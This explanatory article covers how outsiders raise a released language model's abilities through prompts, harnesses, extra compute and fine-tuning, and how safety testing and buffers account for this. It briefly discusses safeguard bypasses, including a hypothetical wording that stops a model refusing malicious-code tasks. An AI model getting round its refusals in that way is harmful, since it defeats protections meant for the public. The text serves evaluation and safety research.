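# Capability gains found by outsiders after an AI model is released

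## What a released model is, and how its abilities can still grow

A large language model is the kind of artificial intelligence behind products such as ChatGPT. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, which its developer sets by training and doesn't change after release. But people can still find ways to get more out of the model. In the months after a release, outsiders try new instructions, build software around the model, use more computing power on each answer or train it further. Occasionally, one of them gets a result well beyond anything the developer's own tests showed. Such an improvement is called a post-release gain.

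Post-release gains matter for safety because developers decide whether to release a model partly by testing what it can do. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment, and current tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a particular harmful capability.

### What is fixed and what is not

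Engineers call the numbers weights, or parameters. Each sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units in a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with smaller, selected sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Training a finished model further on a small set of examples is called fine-tuning, and outsiders can sometimes do it too. Finally, the developer combines the model with a chat window, content filters, web access and other parts to make a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains several models, including GPT-5.

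The weights of today's models largely stay fixed while people use them, although in principle they could keep changing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes this to the tendency of a network that keeps learning new tasks to get worse at the old ones.

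Everything around the weights can still change. The user writes the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and can add documents or data. The user can often choose how much inference compute to use, meaning the computing that goes into running a model rather than training it. A user with some programming skill can also build a harness, which is software that feeds the model prompts, gives it tools and memory, and checks or combines its answers. Many researchers call this a scaffold.

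An experiment from November 2026 shows some of the settings that testers choose when they run a model. For *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers had two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, write a neural network that steers a tractor. They set the reasoning effort to high and capped each reply at 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for one model and up to 128,000 for the other. They didn't let the models use tools, search the web or run code, and they ran every simulation in their own harness. Another team could have given the same weights the same task with code execution switched on, and might have got a different result.

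Some of these settings used to be separate products. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, now directs users of the former model o3-pro to the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, warns that the same model's capabilities may also differ materially between the providers that host it, for instance because some let it process less text at a time.

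### Tests before release, and elicitation

Before release, a developer runs dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger protection. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the model comes too close to the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or tightening security around the weights. Then it decides whether to release the model, and to whom.

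All of this depends on test scores, which in turn depend on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. Testers can write prompts that make the model break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, wrap the model in a harness, or have several copies criticise one another.

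Suppose someone pastes a year of bank statements into a chatbot and asks how much they spent on groceries. The model gets the total right three times in ten when it answers immediately, and nine times in ten when it is given a calculator and told to sort the entries first. A tester who tried only the first method would report 30%. The elicitation gap is the difference between the result of a test and the result of the best available method, here 60 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a statement about what a model can do really describes a test configuration if it doesn't say how the model was made to do it.

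Testing can also overstate what a model can do. This happens when someone keeps adjusting prompts against the same questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another. When an outsider claims to have found a gain, it is worth checking whether they kept the two sets separate.

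Because elicitation is never finished, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a safety buffer. Protective measures would start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous, which leaves room for later improvements. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, suggested a similar margin to allow for both the developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and the efforts of "malicious or reckless external actors".

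### Three routes to more ability

Goemans and colleagues sort the ways in which ability can grow without a better underlying model into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from using more computing on the same task. A model can use it for one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects itself, or for many short attempts, of which one may succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect on narrow hacking exercises, rated by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. For the strongest recent models, the exercise length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. An individual could afford such a run. In earlier tests with the security company Irregular, reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token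 limit cost about $10 on average.

More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve can mean either that more computing is useless for the task or that the test's setup prevented the model from using it.

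Systems gain comes from the tools, elaborate prompts and harnesses that people build around a model, and from fine-tuning it for a narrow purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, to compare the strongest models in a bare-bones harness with the strongest models in the best harness made by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, and AISI could not say whether harnesses matter less now, the tasks have become too easy to show a difference, or harness builders need time to catch up with new models. Goemans and colleagues grant that most systems built on top of models add nothing notable to what the best models can do, but they worry about the few that do, because instructions for building a harness spread freely once published.

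Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. For example, if an intelligence agency gave a model its private list of unrepaired flaws in phone software, the model might plan break-ins that the developer's tests could not have revealed.

There is little evidence on the size of asset gains, as one would expect of secret material. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The figure comes from Davidson and colleagues, who express improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. If a prompting trick raises a model's score to that of a similar model trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. But the gains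 above 1,000 in their table come either from training on cleaned-up science and mathematics text, combined with a vote among many answers, or from teaching a model to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence of how much a secret archive would add.

In practice, people combine these routes. A bug-hunting system needs a harness that directs its search and a budget large enough to try many leads. The underlying model still limits what either can achieve, and the best-known demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection themselves and answer that even if the highest achievable capability doesn't rise, cheap enhancements let more people reach dangerous levels below it.

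### Gain, bypass and added ability

The three routes describe how a model's abilities can grow after release, but judging a safety test depends on how a new result relates to what the developer already knew.

A post-release gain in the strict sense shows that the model could do more than the developer's tests found. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. If the developer had measured the ability, judged it dangerous and trained the model to refuse, then a user who gets past the refusal with a cover story has found only a weakness in the safeguard, because the developer already knew about the ability. Goemans and colleagues call roughly these two cases "elicitation failure" and "mitigation failure". In a third case, added ability, an outsider uses training or special data to put something into the model, or alongside it, that was not there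 at release. Even faultless tests by the developer may not have measured this ability.

Suppose a developer gives its model 50 programs with hidden flaws and one try at each, and the model finds 5. After release, a student writes a harness that lets the model run the programs and test suspected flaws, and it finds 22. The weights are unchanged and no safeguard had been blocking the model, so this counts as a capability gain.

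Further training can add an ability that no prompt could have drawn out of the released model. For example, a hospital could download a model and train it on its own unpublished records of a rare disease, and the model could learn to recognise that disease.

Getting past a model's refusals can be both a safeguard bypass and a capability gain. For example, a developer tests whether its model can write malicious code, but leaves the safeguards on. Of 100 tasks, the model refuses 60, fails 25 and completes 15, so the developer reports a score of 15%. Later somebody finds a wording that stops the refusals, and the model completes 55. The wording bypasses a safeguard, but the result also reveals an ability that nobody had measured, so it is a gain as well. If the developer had run the test with the refusals removed and recorded 55, the later result would have been only a bypass.

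Testers can prevent such cases. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which testers should fix or work around because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. NAAIMES asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. Without that record, an outsider's higher score is hard to interpret.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell a gain from an added ability, because further training can either bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. METR's rule of thumb is that if a little training data fixes a failure, and the same fix works on nearly all other kinds of task, the model already had the underlying ability. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment, and a fair number of real cases will probably remain debatable.

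### What each form of access allows

How much an outsider can do by any of these routes depends on how the developer releases the model. A chat product allows the least, since users can do little more than try prompts and supply data. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes such hosted access as usually limited to simple input and output. Chat products have since gained web access and other tools, but the developer chooses which ones.

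An API lets outsiders' software send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Outsiders can build harnesses around the model and use large amounts of inference compute, but they can't access the weights, and the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement.

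A few developers also let customers fine-tune models through the API. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes one version, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can use the changed model but never holds a copy, so the provider can screen the training data and watch for abuse, as *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) notes. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. From January 6, 2027, existing customers can't start new training jobs either, though the models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

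With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. They can then use every route to new abilities, including fine-tuning on any data, and can remove safeguards. Hosting sites can stop casual users by taking a model down, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a determined person can still find a copy, and the developer cannot make anyone install a repaired version. METR therefore bases the amount of elicitation in a test on how the model is released. If outsiders could get the weights, by download or by theft, testers should assume that someone will fine-tune them. If the developer keeps the weights secure but releases the model widely, testers should still expect many people to try many prompts and tools, with results that METR considers hard to bound in advance.

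## The first evidence: prompts for GPT-3 and attempts to measure such gains

### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early example of a post-release gain. It found that text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered through its API, solved about four times as many school arithmetic word problems when the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step".

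A language model writes one token at a time, so if it has to give the result straight away, it must do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. Writing out its working lets it take one step at a time and build on the steps it has already written.

The researchers used two prompts for each question. The first contained the question and the added sentence, and the model wrote out its working. They then pasted that working into a second prompt, which ended with words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in a number. For comparison, they gave the model the same questions with only the answer prompt.

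Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. A copy of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems had scored only 33% on GSM8K. The sentence also raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

It didn't help in every case. Scores barely changed on two of the 12 sets of questions, both of which consisted of easy arithmetic. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Small models gained little or nothing.

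Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 wordings on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. So the extra words helped only if they encouraged reasoning. Because the researchers compared the wordings on MultiArith, the 78.7% for the best one may slightly overstate its benefit, but the same wording also quadrupled the score on GSM8K.

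A few months earlier, Jason Wei and colleagues had introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes several worked solutions for the model to imitate. With eight worked solutions, text-davinci-002 scored even higher, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues showed that a user could get most of the benefit without writing any examples.

This was a gain in ability, since the added sentence didn't bypass any safeguard. School arithmetic is harmless, but the case showed that people could use a model for months without noticing a large part of what it could do, and that text anyone can type could be enough to bring it out.

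The apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, came from a misleadingly low starting score. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the added sentence. But when the researchers ended the prompts with a plain "The answer is" instead, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong format.

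### What happened to the trick

Developers have since trained models to reason in writing without being prompted. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers now do this by default and that users can no longer switch it off.

Asking a model to think step by step now achieves much less. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the request added little or nothing to the accuracy of models built to reason, while making them take 20% to 80% longer. With other models, it raised average scores slightly but made the answers more variable, so a model sometimes got a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

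Step-by-step reasoning may still matter, but its value is hard to measure. A tester needs to know how the model does without it, and many models reason even when the prompt tells them not to. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to show no working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing had prevented models from doing this.

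They then left the models no room for reasoning by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting off the output after 16 more tokens. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, a step-by-step prompt improved its score by 2.7 points over a request for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over the forced answer. Most of the 16-point gain was therefore already present when they simply asked for the answer.

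This is fairly good news for safety testing, at least with this technique. Outsiders had to discover it in 2022, but it is now built into the model, so a developer's tests will include it unless someone deliberately excludes it.

Other popular prompting tricks have done less well in tests. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions. Telling a model it was an expert brought no consistent benefit and sometimes made it less accurate. Prompts can still matter a lot in particular cases. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, got very different results from the same model after small changes to the prompt or the scoring.

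### Converting gains into training compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing enhancements, because thirty points on GSM8K and thirty points on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into equivalent amounts of training compute, which tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks.

They sorted the techniques they reviewed into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser or a calculator. Prompting enhancements change the text of the model's input. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work, often across several copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce many answers and use a procedure to pick one. Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning. The table gives one example of each from their survey.

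| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and compares possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times higher |
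| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | A model fine-tuned on coding puzzles that it wrote and solved itself | over 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | unchanged |

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of the enhanced model and C′ is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

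Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. For example, Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller version by more than moving to the larger one did, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

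When the data contained no such pair, they sometimes estimated how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose a score rises 10 points each time training compute grows tenfold, and a new harness adds 12 points. The harness is worth 1.2 tenfold increases, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10^1.2, or about 16. They used this calculation for a technique that trains a model to check every step of a mathematical solution. The technique added 8 points, and training with 200 times more compute had added 20, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

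Most of the gains were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. Davidson and colleagues summarised this in a shorter account as 5 to 20 times more training compute at under 1% of the cost. The cost figure excludes human labour, such as the 800,000 human labels used for the step-checking method, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each. It also excludes the higher cost of each answer, although that matters little to someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

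### How far to trust the numbers

The low costs are probably the survey's most reliable finding, because they follow from published figures on how much data each method used. Its estimates of the gains are much less reliable.

If the score rises only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 10, the same 12-point gain from the harness is equivalent to using 10^2.4, or about 250, times the compute. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a very large compute-equivalent gain can mean that an enhancement is powerful, but it can also mean that bigger models are hardly any better at that particular test. One of their own estimates, about 400 for LATS on a set of research questions, relies on a line fitted to just two models.

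The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Toolformer, a small model trained to use several tools, had a gain of more than 20 on questions about facts and arithmetic. It also had a translation tool but did not improve significantly at translation. Researchers who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does best, so a survey of their papers will be biased towards large gains.

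The original estimate for chain-of-thought prompting compared a smaller model with a good prompt to PaLM's largest version, which was easier to match because it had received too little training for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family of models, they found gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1.2 and 2 on seven sets of questions. They could not calculate a meaningful gain on an eighth set, because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of the new questions were less mathematical than the original ones, which explains part of the drop. Still, on ordinary tasks, chain-of-thought prompting apparently improved performance no more than doubling the training compute would have.

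The measure can't be applied to many agents. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, however much compute went into it, so no value of C′ would let it match a model with those tools.

Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong. If a prompt and a harness each give a tenfold gain, the combined gain may be less than a hundredfold, because the harness may help partly by making the model work in steps, which the prompt already does. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish in this way, but found too few studies that reported enhancements both separately and together to test this.

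The survey suggests how much a trained model might be improved, but not how much of that improvement outsiders could achieve, because several of the methods came from developers working on their own models. OpenAI, for instance, built both WebGPT and InstructGPT, and the latter produced the highest gain in the survey. Few outsiders could have done the same at the time.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

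In March 2024, METR published an experiment that separated the developer's contribution from an outsider's. METR built a series of agents, in each of which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and sees the result.

METR first tested GPT-4 as it was after pre-training, then the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. All three ran in the same simple harness, so the differences came almost entirely from OpenAI's further training. METR then kept the June version and improved the harness, switching to OpenAI's own message format and adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose between them. METR also ran the four harnesses with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model.

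The agents attempted 195 tasks that METR had not used while developing the agents. They had to repair faulty servers, build small web services, answer hard science questions with the help of the web and make rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

The simple agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the raw model and 30% with the June version. METR's own improvements then raised this to 38%. OpenAI's training had therefore added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements added 8 points, about a third as much.

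OpenAI's share includes training from before GPT-4's release, so the 8 points are the better guide to what an outsider might add. But the 30% and the 38% each have a margin of error of 6 points, and METR did not find the difference between them statistically significant. If the two errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points.

METR gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks that it expected to show differences between these agents, which would exaggerate the gains. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so OpenAI's training may look more effective than it was. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's API and left out several obvious techniques, so someone with the weights might have achieved a good deal more. The tasks were also mostly harmless, and OpenAI may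 have put less effort into the skills needed for dangerous ones, which would leave more gains for others to find.

An outsider's harness can also make a model perform worse. METR tried two public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent with the same model.

METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* presents the study as a basis for rough predictions about later enhancements. The clearest lesson is that testers should train a model to follow instructions and use tools before they measure how dangerous it is. A test of raw GPT-4 would have missed most of what the finished product could do, and no reasonable safety buffer would have covered the difference. METR thought that once a developer has done this training well, dramatic improvements are probably hard to achieve, so a moderate buffer would be enough. But it called its results inconclusive and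 expected that substantial room for improvement remained. AISI's later comparison of harnesses on coding tasks suggests that METR was right to be cautious.

### How large a safety buffer should be

Davidson and colleagues took the idea of a safety buffer from the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic (2023) set the buffer at a factor of 6 in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the compute it would take to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique.

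Anthropic needed a buffer mainly because it planned to test models for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold during training. A model could pass a capability threshold between two tests without anyone noticing. If the tests triggered a warning at a level sixfold below the threshold, training could continue safely until the next round.

The policy accounted for known enhancements separately from the buffer. A model counted as having reached the threshold if the best techniques known at the time could bring it there at an extra cost of less than 1% of the cost of training. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The buffer therefore had to cover only overshoot during training and methods that nobody had found yet.

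Anthropic built the buffer into the scoring. In its tests of whether a model could act autonomously, the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the warning. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one with little effort.

The policy also covered released models that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. It expected the buffer to mean that it would rarely have to withdraw a model. The policy has since changed a good deal, and version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on April 2, 2026.

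Whether a factor of 6 is enough depends on how quickly new enhancements appear. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that rate for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model would become in the years after someone published or stole its weights.

They started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added more techniques and adjusted each gain to a hypothetical average task. For chain-of-thought prompting, for example, they chose a gain of about 3, between the original estimate of 9 and later estimates of around 1.5.

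To combine the five kinds of enhancement, Lifland and colleagues counted the largest gain in full and shrank the others before multiplying them together. They raised the second-largest gain to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. If the best kind is worth 100 and the next is worth 10, the two together are worth 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400, instead of the 1,000 that plain multiplication would give. They called the constant 0.6 arbitrary. In their only real example of two enhancements combined, the gains multiplied almost perfectly.

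On this basis, the total gain from enhancements had grown about tenfold a year. Other values of the constant that they considered defensible gave growth of about fourfold to about fortyfold a year.

These rates are hard to believe for any single model. Applied to the category totals for October 2023, the formula gives a combined gain of roughly 45,000. If that held for GPT-3, the enhanced model would match one trained with several hundred times the compute that Davidson and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. Nobody has achieved a gain close to that with GPT-3. Lifland and colleagues themselves argued that gains must have a ceiling, since no enhancement would make GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

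Even so, the forecast helps show why the choice of buffer matters. At a tenfold gain each year, new enhancements would use up a sixfold buffer in about nine months. The buffer would last about sixteen months at the lowest forecast rate and about six at the highest. A company that tests its released models every three months could keep ahead of any of these rates, but one that tests once and then publishes the weights could not, because the model will still be in circulation after the buffer is used up.

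Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the unit. They recommended that future work focus on raw performance, use tests relevant to dangerous abilities, and apply many combinations of enhancements to the same base model. METR's GPT-4 series kept the base model fixed, but it covered only one sequence of improvements, on tasks that METR had not designed to measure danger.

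## Outside harnesses on puzzle and coding tests, 2024 to 2026

METR's harness improved GPT-4's performance so little that the gain could have been due to chance. Outsiders have since achieved much larger gains on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles, and the organisation that runs it has confirmed some of these gains.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by mirroring a shape or filling in every enclosed area. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for it, and that solving one takes only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four.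 In 2025, the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder collection called ARC-AGI-2. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles. ARC Prize publishes some puzzles, which a model may have seen in training along with their answers. It uses a "semi-private" set of 120 to check commercial models and keeps another 120 fully private.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

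Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (June 2024) that he had solved half of a sample of the public puzzles with GPT-4o. OpenAI had released the model the month before. Greenblatt asked it to write a short Python program that carried out each puzzle's rule, rather than to give the finished grid. Anyone can test such a program on the example pairs without knowing the answer.

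GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what each had produced, and prompted it to correct them, which yielded about 3,000 more programs. The software then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

With 1,024 programs per puzzle, he solved 25% of the puzzles using his first prompt and 30% using his best. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. All the uncorrected programs together reached 37%, and the corrections raised that to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt, or 1.5 million with his first. The work took him six days. He said in the comments on his post that it cost about $40,000.

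The 50% score came from only 100 puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. The public puzzles were on the internet, so OpenAI may have trained on them. Readers pointed out that some earlier systems had done as well or better on the same public puzzles, and Greenblatt qualified his claim to a record. He then submitted a smaller version, which generated 2,048 programs per puzzle, to be tested on puzzles that ARC Prize had held back. ARC Prize scored it at 43%, which put it first on the new leaderboard.

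Some readers objected that the achievement was Greenblatt's rather than GPT-4o's, since he had devised the method and the model did only some of the work. He answered that both deserved credit, and that he had spent much of his time making the puzzles easier for the model to see. GPT-4o couldn't read the colours in a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12, so he also supplied the grids as text and marked the cells that changed. In a plain test, this trouble reading the grids would have looked like poor reasoning. How the credit is divided hardly matters for safety, because anyone who copies the code gets the combined result.

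Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how he read about Greenblatt's 43% and set out to develop Greenblatt's idea further with a model from Anthropic. One reader had asked Greenblatt to consider deleting his post, on the grounds that getting more out of a model makes it more capable. Greenblatt replied that he had thought about this, and that the most worrying effect, hype, didn't seem too bad.

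### Poetiq and the refinement loop

Late in 2025, a company called Poetiq used a harness to score higher on ARC-AGI-2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro than Google's own premium product, Deep Think, did. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31%, at $0.81 a puzzle, to 54%, at $31 a puzzle. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer, scored 45% at about $77 a puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq published its solver. The company had six people and did no retraining, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*.

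The harness cost 38 times as much per puzzle as the plain model, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute. But Deep Think cost more than twice as much as the harness and did worse, so how the harness used that compute evidently mattered too.

ARC Prize calls the method a refinement loop. The model proposes a solution, software checks it, and the model uses the result to improve the next version. Suppose a puzzle has grids of one row, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black. The first example turns 1 0 0 into 0 0 1, and the second turns 2 3 0 into 0 3 2. The solver has to give the output for 4 5 6 7.

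1. The harness sends the examples to the model and requests a program. The model guesses that coloured cells slide to the right-hand edge, and writes code for that.
2. The harness runs the program on both examples. It turns 1 0 0 into 0 0 1, but turns 2 3 0 into 0 2 3.
3. The harness compares these rows with the correct ones and reports that the last two cells of the second example are wrong.
4. The model revises its guess. Its new program reverses the row.
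5. Both examples now match, so the harness stops revising, runs the program on 4 5 6 7 and submits 7 6 5 4.

A program that only swapped the first and last cells would also have passed step 5, because swapping them reverses a row of three. On the longer row, it gives 7 5 6 4. Passing every example therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. To address this, Poetiq's harness runs the loop several times independently and looks for agreement.

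*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a more elaborate version by Imbue, another AI company. Imbue initially drew on Poetiq's prompts for inspiration but searched for solutions differently. Its harness keeps a growing collection of programs for each puzzle and usually picks a high-scoring one for the model to improve. A quarter of the time, it gives the model three programs to combine. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score well enough. Success on the examples makes up 90% of a program's score. Another 7% comes from a second model's assessment of whether the rule will carry over to the new grid, and 3% from how simple the code is. These two smaller parts of the score are meant to catch programs that pass the examples but would fail the test. In one puzzle, for instance, all the examples contain a red dividing line, but the line in one of the test grids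 is yellow, so a program that looks for red would fail.

### Using the same harness with another model

A harness is more of a problem if it also works with models it wasn't built for, because it can then improve many models at once, including some that their developers tested before it existed. Developers could treat a harness that worked with only one model as an isolated surprise.

Poetiq told ARC Prize that its solver had worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly twice the cost. ARC Prize didn't verify that claim or Poetiq's later score of 75% with GPT-5.2, which The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports. The later score came from the public puzzles, and Poetiq has noted that many models do much better on those than on the held-back ones.

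In May 2026, Poetiq reported a similar result for programming. It tuned a harness on Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the model's score from 78.6% to 90.9%, then reused it unchanged on GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. By these figures, which are again the company's own, much of the benefit carried over to GPT-5.5, since the harness removed 41% of its failures, compared with 57% of Gemini's.

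Imbue used the same code and prompts with three models of very different strength. All three improved, though Imbue could test them only on the public puzzles because ARC Prize had paused checks of new community entries.

| Harness and model | Model alone | With harness | Cost per puzzle | Source of the harness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize, semi-private puzzles |
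| Poetiq, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | similar to Gemini 3 Pro's 54% | about $60 | Poetiq |
| Imbue, Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | Imbue, public puzzles |
| Imbue, Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | Imbue, public puzzles |
| Imbue, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | Imbue, public puzzles |

The most careful evidence comes from mathematics. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) chose a harness based on its results with one small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 250 problems. The harness looks up similar problems in a library of at least 500,000 solved ones and shows them to the model. Lee and colleagues then tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems, using the original model and four others that had not been used to choose the harness. All five improved, by 4.7 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano gained 8.7 points and GPT-5.4 mini only 1.6.

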